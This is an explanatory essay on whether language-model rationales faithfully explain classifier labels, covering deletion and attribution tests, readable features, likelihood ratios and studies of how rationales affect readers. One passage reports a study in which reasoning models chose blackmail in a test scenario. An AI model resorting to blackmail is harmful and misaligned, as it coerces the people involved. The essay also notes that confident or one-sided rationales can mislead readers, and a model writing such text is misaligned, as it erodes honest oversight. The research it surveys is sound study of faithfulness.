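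The programmer could instead prompt the generating model to argue for whichever label the classifier chose. That would remove the contradiction, but the argument would be a guess about a decision the generating model had no part in. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) similarly warns that a plausible description of an image may not reflect the evidence an image classifier used.

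In one version of the basic design, the gap between verdict and label has an exact formula. Buckmann and Hill, two researchers at the Bank of England, derive it in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* for final-layer vectors taken just before the model answers. In simplified form,

w · v + b = (l_for − l_against) + c + o

Here l_for and l_against are the model's own scores for the two answers, so their difference gives the verdict. The term c is the classifier's correction to those scores, such as a shift towards the more common label. The term o comes from directions in the vector that don't affect the two scores.

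Suppose the three terms are 2.0, −0.5 and −2.3. The verdict is "for", but the total is −0.8, so the classifier gives "for" a probability of 0.31 and outputs "against". A faithful rationale could explain the 2.0 but not the other two terms. Those terms can matter a lot in practice. Buckmann and Hill found that classifiers trained on the whole vector did better than those trained only on the model's answer scores.

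### Why the weights don't correspond to sentences

In the film-review example, each weight corresponded to a named feature, such as the number of positive words. A final-token vector contains thousands of unnamed numbers. Through attention, any sentence, such as "The praise is sarcastic", can affect all of them, so no group of weights corresponds to a single sentence.

Very different sets of weights can also work about equally well. With larger training samples, Buckmann and Hill could often match their full classifier's performance using fewer than 5 of the 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B's vectors. The numbers are highly correlated, so many different combinations give the classifier much the same information. A large weight on the 2,071st number therefore doesn't mean that a classifier trained without that number would perform worse.

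Even the sign of a weight can be misleading. Suppose a vector has two numbers, h₁ = s + d and h₂ = d, where s is 1 for "for" posts and −1 for "against" posts, and d depends only on the length of the rationale. The best score is h₁ − h₂, which equals s. The weight of −1 on h₂ only cancels the effect of length on h₁, but someone reading the weights might conclude that long rationales make a "for" prediction less likely. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that distractors like d largely determine the direction of a linear model's weights. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) describes similar difficulties with classifiers trained on brain recordings, where the inputs are numerous, noisy and highly correlated.

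*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models. It uses "filter" for the direction that best predicts a concept from the hidden state, here (1, −1), and "pattern" for the direction in which the hidden state changes with the concept, here (1, 0). Computing the pattern would correct the mistake about length, but it wouldn't name the numbers or connect them to sentences.

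### Deleting sentences from the rationale

A more direct test is to change the rationale and see whether the label changes. The programmer deletes a sentence, runs the generating model over the post and the shortened rationale, and applies the same classifier to the new final-token vector. Suppose that the classifier gives "for" a probability of 0.90 with the full summit rationale (minus its stated verdict) and 0.45 with no rationale. The other numbers in this invented example are:

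| Part of the rationale | Probability of "for" with only this part | Probability of "for" without this part |
|---|---|---|
| The praise is sarcastic | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| The writer mocks the delegates for doing too little | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Someone who complains of too little action wants more | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Deleting the whole rationale changes the label to "against", so the label depends on at least some of it. But deleting any one of its three parts leaves the label at "for", because the other two are enough to keep it there. The tests Sun uses count only label changes, so they would give all three parts a score of zero.

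Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, instead measure changes in probability, using rationales about whether a claim on social media is real or fake. If E is a rationale, x the claim and ŷ the predicted label, then the contribution of step l is

Δ_l = log P(ŷ | x, E) − log P(ŷ | x, E without step l)

A negative Δ_l means the step made the prediction less confident. The necessity score is the average contribution (or zero if that average is negative) multiplied by the share of steps that don't have a negative Δ_l. It therefore measures how much individual steps contribute, not whether the label depends on having a rationale at all. In the table, the contributions are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.12, so the score is about 0.05, even though deleting the whole rationale would change the label.

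To test sufficiency, the researchers rank the steps by contribution and find the smallest number κ of top steps for which

log P(ŷ | x, E_top-κ) ≥ 0.99 · log P(ŷ | x, E)

The ranking can put the wrong step first when steps overlap. In the table, "wants more" would rank first, although it is the only part that can't produce the label "for" by itself.

Among rationales with correct predictions, Wang and colleagues found that 42.85% of steps contributed negatively. Two steps were sufficient in about 2.8% of these rationales, and four or fewer in about 12.9%. The sufficiency figures may be too low because the printed formula sets the threshold at 0.99 times the full rationale's log-probability. Log-probabilities are negative, so this multiplication raises the threshold. The selected steps must then give slightly more confidence than the full rationale, and the full rationale itself would not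 count as sufficient.

A nearly identical share of steps, 41.55%, had a negative contribution when the prediction was wrong. A contribution measures how far a step moves the model towards its prediction, whether or not the step is true. These results also describe a language model's confidence in a verdict. To test a downstream classifier, the programmer would replace P with the classifier's probability, computed from a new vector for each edit.

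The claim x stays in the input throughout, so a "sufficient" set of steps may depend on information from the claim. Researchers can test whether a rationale is sufficient by itself by training a classifier on rationales alone. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026), such a classifier did significantly worse than one trained on the reports, or on the reports and rationales together. This result is about the whole dataset and doesn't explain any particular label.

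Deletion tests can also disagree about which part of a rationale is the best explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare two common measures. If s is the classifier's probability for its label, R the part named as the explanation and E the full text, then

comprehensiveness = s(E) − s(E without R)

sufficiency = s(E) − s(R)

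A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low value for sufficiency. In the invented table, "The praise is sarcastic" has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.10, while "wants more" has 0.10 and 0.42. "Wants more" is therefore better on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible, and argue that the choice of measure must be justified by what the explanation is for. For example, comprehensiveness is more useful for deciding which sentence to correct, while sufficiency is more useful for finding a short text that would give the same label.

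### Text the model would never write

An edited rationale can be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) notes this problem with deleting tokens and describes a milder method that masks only a fraction of each token's embedding, depending on the token's importance. Deleting the last sentence also changes where the final-token vector is taken from, and that alone can change the label.

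Replacing a sentence has similar problems. If a programmer reversed "The praise is sarcastic" but kept the sentence about mocking delegates, the generating model would be unlikely to write the resulting text, so the test may reveal little about how the classifier normally behaves.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared artificial edits to a model's reasoning with sentences the model wrote itself. They gave reasoning models a scenario where blackmail was possible and inserted sentences that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or took from other reasoning had almost no effect. The researchers then had the model generate many possible sentences at the same point and chose those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

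A model that continues writing from the point of a deletion may also restate the deleted idea, for example by writing "the tone is ironic" two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed absent before measuring its effect. They studied the models' own decisions, but a programmer could do the same with a downstream classifier by comparing its labels on rationales with and without the idea.

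Deleting a sentence from a fixed rationale measures how the classifier responds to the edited input, while regenerating the rest of the rationale measures what the whole system would have done if the model had not written that sentence. Regenerating also takes a lot of computation. The researchers generated 100 continuations for each sentence, and at that rate, explaining the label of one post with a three-sentence rationale would require 300 new rationales.

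### Attributing the score to tokens

Integrated gradients is a method that gives every token a share of the classifier's score without deleting anything. The programmer chooses a neutral baseline, such as embeddings of all zeros, and moves gradually from the baseline to the real input. If z is the classifier's score, e_i the embedding of token i and e′_i its baseline, the token's share is

A_i = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫ (∂z/∂e_i) dt, for t from 0 to 1

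where the derivative is taken at e′ + t(e − e′). The shares add up to z(e) − z(e′), the difference in score between the real input and the baseline. The programmer can therefore add up the shares of the post and the rationale separately. If most of the score comes from the post, someone who reads only the rationale is missing most of the explanation.

The shares depend on the baseline and are calculated with the rationale held fixed. The word "sarcastic" may get a large share even though the language model wrote it only because of "Wonderful" in the post. Giving each token a single share also hides combinations, such as positive words that count as scorn only because of what follows. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) checks the shares by masking words in order of importance, which has the same problems as deletion. Shanklin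 and colleagues also consider checking whether the shares predict how the score changes when the input changes, and show that this check can rank explanations differently from both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Yes/no questions as features

A programmer can avoid many of these difficulties by giving the classifier inputs that people can read. *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)* (Muric, Delay and Minton, 2024) does this with a language model's answers to fixed yes/no questions. For the question "Does this patient speak English?", GPT-4 might suggest four more questions, such as whether the medical records mention an interpreter. A language model then answers all five questions for each document. "Yes" becomes 1, "no" becomes 0 and "unknown" becomes 0.5, and these five numbers are the classifier's feature vector.

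For the summit post, a logistic regression with three such features might compute

z = −0.4 + 0.2 · (sarcastic) + 1.5 · (complains of too little action) − 2.0 · (doubts climate change)

If the answers are yes, yes and no, then z = 1.3 and the probability of "for" is 0.79. Changing the answer about too little action to "no" would lower z to −0.2 and change the label to "against". This is an exact account of the classifier's step, and it doesn't require any strange text. But it doesn't explain why the language model answered "yes", so each answer has the same problems of faithfulness as a larger verdict.

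On 17 tasks, mostly about medical records, the method raised the average micro-F1 (which equals accuracy here) over asking the main question alone, from 0.683 to 0.845 with GPT-3.5 and from 0.700 to 0.892 with GPT-4. On the only stance task, tweets about Catalan independence, GPT-4's score rose less, from 0.562 to 0.604. The method's averages are probably too high, because Muric and colleagues tried seven kinds of classifier and chose the best one for each task by its test score. Some of the gain may also come from the classifiers learning which label is more common, since several of the medical tasks had very unbalanced labels. They did not compare the answers with hidden-state vectors, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using readable inputs. Some of the classifiers they tried, such as random forests, are much harder to read than the formula above.

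*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) used logistic regression as the classifier throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed ten yes/no features, then replaced the less useful ones over 15 rounds after seeing the classifier's errors. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Task | Word frequencies | Ten yes/no features | Claude Haiku 4.5's own label |
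|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 80.0 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotion | 31.3 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk | 62.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

The readable classifier scored 8.4 points lower than the model's own label on news topics, but no lower on the other tasks. On credit risk, the model had labeled 81% of applicants "at risk" when only half were. The test sets had about 100 examples each, so the small difference on emotions is uncertain. Butler and colleagues warn that wrong answers from the language model can corrupt an otherwise transparent classifier, and they recommend checking those answers separately from the final labels.

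*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) includes embeddings in its comparison and reports that readable features reached accuracy comparable to that of the best methods. Using readable inputs therefore need not reduce accuracy much, at least when a few questions cover what matters for the task.

### Explaining an opaque vector through the post

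Buckmann and Hill kept the opaque vector but left out the rationale. They trained a logistic regression on prompt-end states from Llama 2 7B, and explained each label by deleting words from the original text. The importance of word k is

f_k = d(text) − d(text without word k)

where d is the vector's distance from the boundary between the two labels. The result is a list of words in the post with the amount each one moved the classifier. It contains no argument, so it can't contradict the label, but it also can't describe how the words work together.

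With 100 training examples, the classifiers averaged 80% accuracy on 17 tasks, compared with 62% for Llama's answers and 77% for GPT-4's. To get stable explanations, the researchers reduced each vector to ten numbers, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point with large training samples.

The researchers checked the explanations by marking the positive and negative words in 30 sentences of financial news and comparing the results. The rank correlation between one researcher's marks and the explanations was only 0.31 for single words, but 0.66 when they deleted whole phrases, which kept the remaining text grammatical. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible. A low correlation wouldn't prove them unfaithful, because the classifier might depend on words people consider irrelevant.

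### Summaries that a clinician can read

*Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (Kim, Imieye and Yin, 2025) uses a form of re-encoding. GPT-5.5 summarized the user's mental state from a post in one or two sentences. A second model turned that summary into 768 numbers, which the researchers used to train classifiers such as logistic regression. They call the result interpretable because a clinician can read the summary.

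Unlike a final-token vector, the summary lets a clinician read everything the classifier receives about a post. But it doesn't show which of its words affected the decision, or in which direction, and the 768 weights are no easier to interpret than 4,096.

Logistic regression scored about 89% at separating depressive posts from others when it used the summaries, and 84% when it used vectors of the posts themselves. GPT-5.5's own labels scored about 97%, so using the readable summary instead of the model's direct answer lowered the score by about eight points. GPT-5.5's labels were also better at distinguishing depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The summaries did best at grading the severity of depression on a four-level scale, with 58% accuracy.

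The depressive posts came from mental-health datasets, while most of the others came from two Reddit forums where people describe conflicts and embarrassing mistakes. A classifier could therefore have learned to use a summary's mention of guilt over an argument to recognise the forum, whereas a clinician would read the same summary as describing symptoms. Kim and colleagues did not test which parts of the summaries the classifiers used. An easy first test would be to delete a phrase and re-encode the summary, which wouldn't require GPT-5.5 to generate new text.

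## When a rationale is evidence about the text or its author

A clinician who reads in a rationale that a post's author feels guilty and hopeless probably wants to know about the author rather than the classifier. The rationale could help with that even if it misdescribes how the language model reached its verdict, and an accurate account of that process might not help. The rationale helps if the clinician would have been less likely to see one like it had the author been well.

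The likelihood ratio measures this. If C is a claim and E is what the reader observes, such as a convincing rationale for C, then

LR = P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × LR

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 2% of the posts on a website are positive, meaning they have the property a classifier is meant to detect. The classifier flags 80% of the positive posts and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 posts, it flags 16 of the 20 positive ones and 98 of the other 980, so the probability that a flagged post is positive is 16/114, or 14%. The flag's likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, which is fairly strong, but most flags are still wrong because positive posts are so rare.

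Now suppose that each flag comes with a rationale, and that a moderator finds 90% of them convincing whether the flag is right or wrong. Among the flagged posts with convincing rationales, about 14 are positive and 88 are not, so the probability that such a post is positive is still 14%.

At odds of 16 to 98, about six out of seven posts like this one are not positive. The moderator might still treat the rationale as separate evidence from the flag, and assume that a careful argument counts for at least as much as a bare flag. Giving the rationale its own likelihood ratio of 8 would change the odds to 128 to 98, and the moderator would wrongly put the probability that the post is positive at 57%.

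Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the second ratio compares right flags with wrong flags:

LR = P(E | C, flag) / P(E | not C, flag)

Here that ratio is 0.90 / 0.90 = 1. In the basic design, the classifier's input is a vector taken from the rationale, so the flag can hardly be independent of the rationale.

The ratio can differ from 1. The generating model might write vaguer rationales when the flag is wrong, and a moderator could learn to notice that. An ideal reader who had the post would learn nothing more from the rationale, as the argument from Bayes' rule showed, but a moderator with a few seconds per post can't take in everything an ideal reader would, so the rationale could still be informative.

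### From a useful rationale to a true one

One argument for treating useful rationales as evidence has three premises:

1. The rationale helps a classifier predict the label.
2. Anything that helps predict the label carries information about it.
3. Anything that carries information about the label supports the reasons it states.

Experiments can establish the first premise, and Gatto and colleagues did so for some stance datasets. The second premise is true almost by definition if "information" means a statistical association. But the association may involve the rationale's length or a single word, and the label only records what annotators thought.

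The third premise is false. "The author is for climate action" and "the praise is sarcastic" are different claims, and a rationale can have a high likelihood ratio for the first and a ratio of 1 for the second. In the extreme case, a model always argues for the wrong one of two labels, and a classifier could learn to reverse the model's conclusions and be right every time.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, used wrong rationales to train a fake-news detector. They gave Llama 3 a news item with its true label and asked for one rationale that fitted the label and one that went against it. The model also rated the item's credibility in light of each rationale, and the researchers repeated the request until the rating moved in the intended direction or they reached a set limit. One item truthfully reported that the White House was lit in rainbow colours after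 the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. The wrong rationale suggested that the report might be politically motivated and lacked credible sources.

The researchers trained a network to give each news item a vector similar to that of its correct reasoning and unlike that of its wrong reasoning. The prompts for the reasoning contained the true labels, so testing this network on news with reasoning would have been unfair. They trained a second network to imitate the first from the news alone. On the PolitiFact dataset, the second network reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the best rival and 82.5% for a fine-tuned BERT. On one of two Twitter datasets, it reached 97.1%, compared with 93.8% for the best rival.

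The wrong reasoning could serve as a training signal because it was wrong, so the detector's accuracy does not support the claim that the White House report lacked credible sources. It is less clear how much the wrong reasoning contributed to that accuracy. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the training loss to measure their effect, but each part used both correct and wrong reasoning, so the correct reasoning may have produced most of the gain.

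### Rationales as expert opinions

A better argument is that a rationale is like an expert's opinion. Patients believe a radiologist's report even though they can't read the scan, and they don't ask for a faithful account of the radiologist's thinking. If a language model is usually right about sarcasm, its output "The praise is sarcastic" is evidence of sarcasm in much the same way. A rationale can also point the reader to something they can check, such as the line about the glaciers.

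This is a good reply, but it depends on a track record that few rationales have. The record has to cover the claim in question. A model that gets 90% of stance labels right has a record on stance, but not on authors' motives. The record also has to include false cases. A model that calls every scornful post sarcastic will catch all the sarcastic ones, but its statements give little evidence about which ones those are. The cases must resemble the new one, and someone must have established the truth about them without relying on the model. About a fifth of the papers surveyed by Barez and colleagues needed proof of faithfulness to support a central claim, but even proof that a rationale was faithful would not supply such a record. An expert also often has information that the reader lacks, such as a scan, while the generating model may have only the post.

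*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested rationales on readers who could check them. In the study, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no AI help. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a chain of thought leading to a diagnosis. The chain-of-thought group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given the plain diagnosis.

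The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with a chain of thought, about the same as for plain diagnoses (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct). Only the lists were clearly worse, at 63.3% or 80.0%. GPT-4's diagnoses were also right slightly more often with a chain of thought (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the chain of thought had no significant effect. Experts who can see the scans can evidently use rationales without being badly misled, but part of the benefit may have come from GPT-4's better diagnoses.

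### What convincing rationales do to readers

Readers who can't check a rationale have to judge it by how it sounds. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard problems from an engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to say which. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The likelihood ratio of a participant's approval is the share of right answers they accepted divided by the share of wrong answers they accepted.

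| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 1.28 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 1.29 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 | 1.44 |

Even the highest ratio, 1.44, is small. If a moderator's approval of a flag had that ratio, it would raise the probability in the invented example from 14% to 19%. Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing the arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, people who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall (60.4%), and each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

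The one-sided explanations had the weakest connection to how the model had worked, because a different model wrote them afterwards. Participants still rated 83.0% of them as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full reasoning.

An explanation can have an effect without being especially persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation than when they came with none. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to work less well.

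*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice bad reasoning. Each of 800 people saw a scene, described and pictured, and read one argument about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. The researchers had edited some of the arguments to contradict themselves, include an invented detail or skip a necessary step. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the arguments with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound arguments.

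Readers raised no objection to 84.5% of the sound arguments and 60.6% of the incomplete ones, a ratio of 1.4, so a reader's failure to object is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, so inattention may not be the only reason they didn't object. But missing steps were also the most common fault the researchers found in unedited reasoning from six models.

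People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a sound argument (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Confident wording, such as "without doubt", made participants less likely to report an error than neutral wording did (40.5% compared with 47.0%), but did not change their trust. Asking the generating model to write more decisively may therefore make its mistakes harder to find.

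### Confidence scores after reasoning

A moderator could ignore the rationale and use the probability the generating model gives its verdict, but writing the rationale first can make that probability less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested models with and without reasoning on two tasks: detecting unsafe text and detecting answers unsupported by their source documents. Reasoning generally raised accuracy. But when the researchers set the threshold to flag at most 1% of safe texts, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. If 2% of texts were unsafe, about 45% of flags would be correct without reasoning and 22% with it.

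Reasoning pushed most of the probabilities close to 0 or 1, including those for wrong verdicts. For one safe text, the probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote its reasoning. If correct flags also score 99%, no threshold can separate them from errors like this one.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. They attribute it to the reasoning settling the answer before the model states it. The probability of an answer then mostly reflects how well that answer fits the reasoning. For example, once the reasoning includes "wants more", the summit verdict will almost certainly be "for", even if the author is a sceptic.

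The probability after one rationale, p(v | x, r), leaves out the chance that the model would have written a different rationale. Including that chance gives

p(v | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(v | x, r), summed over all possible rationales r

Suppose the model reads the summit post as a complaint about inaction on 60% of runs and as mockery of worried people on the other 40%, and is 99% sure of the matching verdict each time. Any single run looks nearly certain, but the overall probability of "for" is only about 0.60. Sampling ten answers and counting how many agree estimates this figure. Welch and colleagues found that, with reasoning, such agreement remained a reliable guide to which answers were right and often became a better one. Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes on every run.

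*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models were generally overconfident and became more so with deeper reasoning, especially on tasks where the extra reasoning didn't make them more accurate.

Another solution is to train a second model to check the first. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the security company CrowdStrike to reason about security alerts and label each one malicious or benign. Because the reasoning ended with the label, the model then gave that label a probability close to 1 whether it was right or wrong. The second model took the alert, the reasoning and the label as input and predicted whether the label was correct.

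Analysts were willing to close alerts automatically if 98% of the closed alerts were benign. With thresholds set to meet that standard, the system identified 64.8% of the benign alerts in the test data, compared with 21.8% for a model trained to give labels without reasoning. An untrained model used as the judge identified none, because it gave nearly every verdict the same confidence.

This comparison makes the reasoning look better than it was. On test alerts from a later period, only 90.8% of the alerts the reasoning system would have closed were benign, compared with 98.3% for the direct model. At a looser threshold, the direct model found 75.6% of the benign alerts with 89.2% precision, which was more than the reasoning system found at a similar error rate. The reasoning system was better at identifying malicious alerts, finding 53.0% of them with 98.9% precision, while the direct model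 found 34.7% with 98.3% precision. Some of that advantage may have come from processing the alert a second time, since the second model read the alert as well as the reasoning.

Part of the training also shows that a convincing style is weak evidence. For alerts that the first model got wrong, the researchers gave a language model the correct label and asked it to explain why that label was correct. They kept only explanations that "read as genuine independent analysis", although the model had been given the conclusion.

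### Claims about a person

In mental-health screening, a rationale can contain several claims that need different kinds of support. Suppose a post reads, "Haven't slept since Sunday and can't face anyone", and the rationale is that the author has insomnia and is withdrawing from people, which suggests depression. Anyone can check that the post mentions sleep, but reading it can't confirm that the author hasn't slept, and determining whether the author has depression requires a clinical assessment. If the gold label came from annotators, or from the forum where the post appeared, as may have mattered in Kim and colleagues' depression study, high accuracy doesn't validate the claim about depression.

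*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used better information about the people concerned. Its data came from 111 people in Scotland who recorded a minute or two of speech about their lives during the COVID-19 lockdown and filled in a questionnaire on anxiety and depression the same day. Three language models estimated the questionnaire scores from transcripts and listed the words that had influenced their estimates. The estimates correlated moderately with the real scores, between 0.45 and 0.56.

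Of the words that Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B listed, 93–95% were in the transcript. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 77–81%, because it often listed clinical terms such as "social withdrawal" instead of the speaker's words. But words from the transcript can still be poor evidence. The most prominent word in the lists for anxiety was "erm", which the prompt had told the models to look for. The speakers' median age was 62, and Loweimi and colleagues cite research linking older people's hesitations to arousal rather than anxiety.

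They also report that Phi-4 estimated anxiety better when speech-recognition software left out many of the hesitations, with the correlation rising from 0.47 to 0.50. This is weak support, since another version of the software lowered the correlation to 0.43.

Their more important finding is that models can give similar scores but cite different words as reasons. The scores from two models had a correlation of up to 0.87, but of all the words that either model cited for a speaker, both cited only 7–25% on average. A clinician who saw one model's list might take it as the basis for the score, even though another model would have given a similar score and cited mostly different words.

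A rationale can also quote a person accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) suggests that language models may miss psychiatric cases because they weigh symptoms against signs of coping, normal functioning or support from others. A rationale for "not depressed" could then accurately quote someone with real symptoms, and checking the quotations wouldn't reveal that the model had given too much weight to a remark about supportive friends.

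How common a condition is matters as much here as in the moderation example. Suppose half the posts in a training set are positive, and a well-calibrated logistic regression gives a new post a probability of 0.90, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If only 2% of the people being screened have the condition, the probability that the post's author has it is about 16%. Readers can easily forget this when they see a fluent paragraph about the author's symptoms.

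In content moderation, the claim is often that someone has broken a rule or a law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires people who report illegal content to explain their reasons. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues tested whether AI could help people do this. They showed 450 people in Germany a simulated social-media feed with two illegal posts. A third of the participants saw one suggested law with a rationale, a third saw arguments for and against several laws, and the rest had no AI help. Each person with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

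When the AI was wrong, 46.0% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the correct law, compared with 74.0% of those who saw arguments for and against. When it was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, the single suggestion leads to more correct choices overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The interface also highlighted the single suggestion in advance but nothing for the other group, so some of the benefit may have come from removing the recommendation rather than from the arguments.

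Choosing the right law didn't lead people to choose milder measures. When the AI's wrong advice pointed to an overly broad law, 91.7% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, but the difference was not significant. Participants' explanations were no better with either kind of AI help than without it.

Reports written with AI help could also lead a platform to count the same evidence twice. If a user adopts a model's rationale and the platform's classifier relies on a similar model, a reviewer may see a flag, a rationale and the user's complaint that could all come from a single misreading of the post.

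### Checks that give a rationale weight

Quotations are the easiest part of a rationale to check. Software can confirm that the quoted words are in the post, and a person can then judge whether they mean what the rationale claims. In the invented moderation example, suppose the quotations pass both tests for 90% of correct flags and 30% of incorrect ones. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that a flag is correct from 14% to 33%. If quotations pass equally often for correct and incorrect flags, as might happen with "erm", passing doesn't change that probability.

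*Show me the evidence* (2026) gives some reason to prefer rationales built around quotations. In its study of AI-supported fact-checking, explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence did not make people rely on wrong advice more than no explanation did. It also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive, so someone has to look for passages the rationale left out. Loweimi and colleagues recommend trusting only keywords that recur across models or runs. That would remove some arbitrary choices but keep "erm", which was prominent across the models.

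Outside sources can support claims the post can't settle. Another post in which the same author called for a carbon tax would be good evidence about the summit post, and a clinical interview would be good evidence about depression. If the rationale includes a fact from the generating model's training, such as how the previous summit ended, the reader needs a source to check it against.

A programmer can also ask the model for a rationale for the opposite label and show readers both, without revealing which label the model chose. If readers find them equally convincing, the original rationale's persuasiveness is no evidence for its label. For the summit post, a rationale for "against" would have to explain why a sceptic would complain that the delegates had only agreed to talk again. It might not do so convincingly, which would count in favour of the first reading. The test is fair only if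 the model puts equal effort into both rationales, and a model that has already chosen a label may write a weaker case for the other.

The most direct check is to measure error rates on known cases. The programmer collects flagged posts, has someone establish the truth about each without seeing the rationale, and asks other people to rate the rationales without knowing the truth. If the raters find the rationales convincing for 75% of right flags and 60% of wrong ones, a convincing rationale has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and raises the probability that the flag is right from 14% to 17%. This takes a lot of work when positive posts are rare. Finding 200 right flags in the invented example would mean investigating about 1,400 flagged posts. The results can also go out of date quickly. The precision of Khanna and colleagues' system on benign alerts fell from 98.0% in one two-week period to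 90.8% in the following week.
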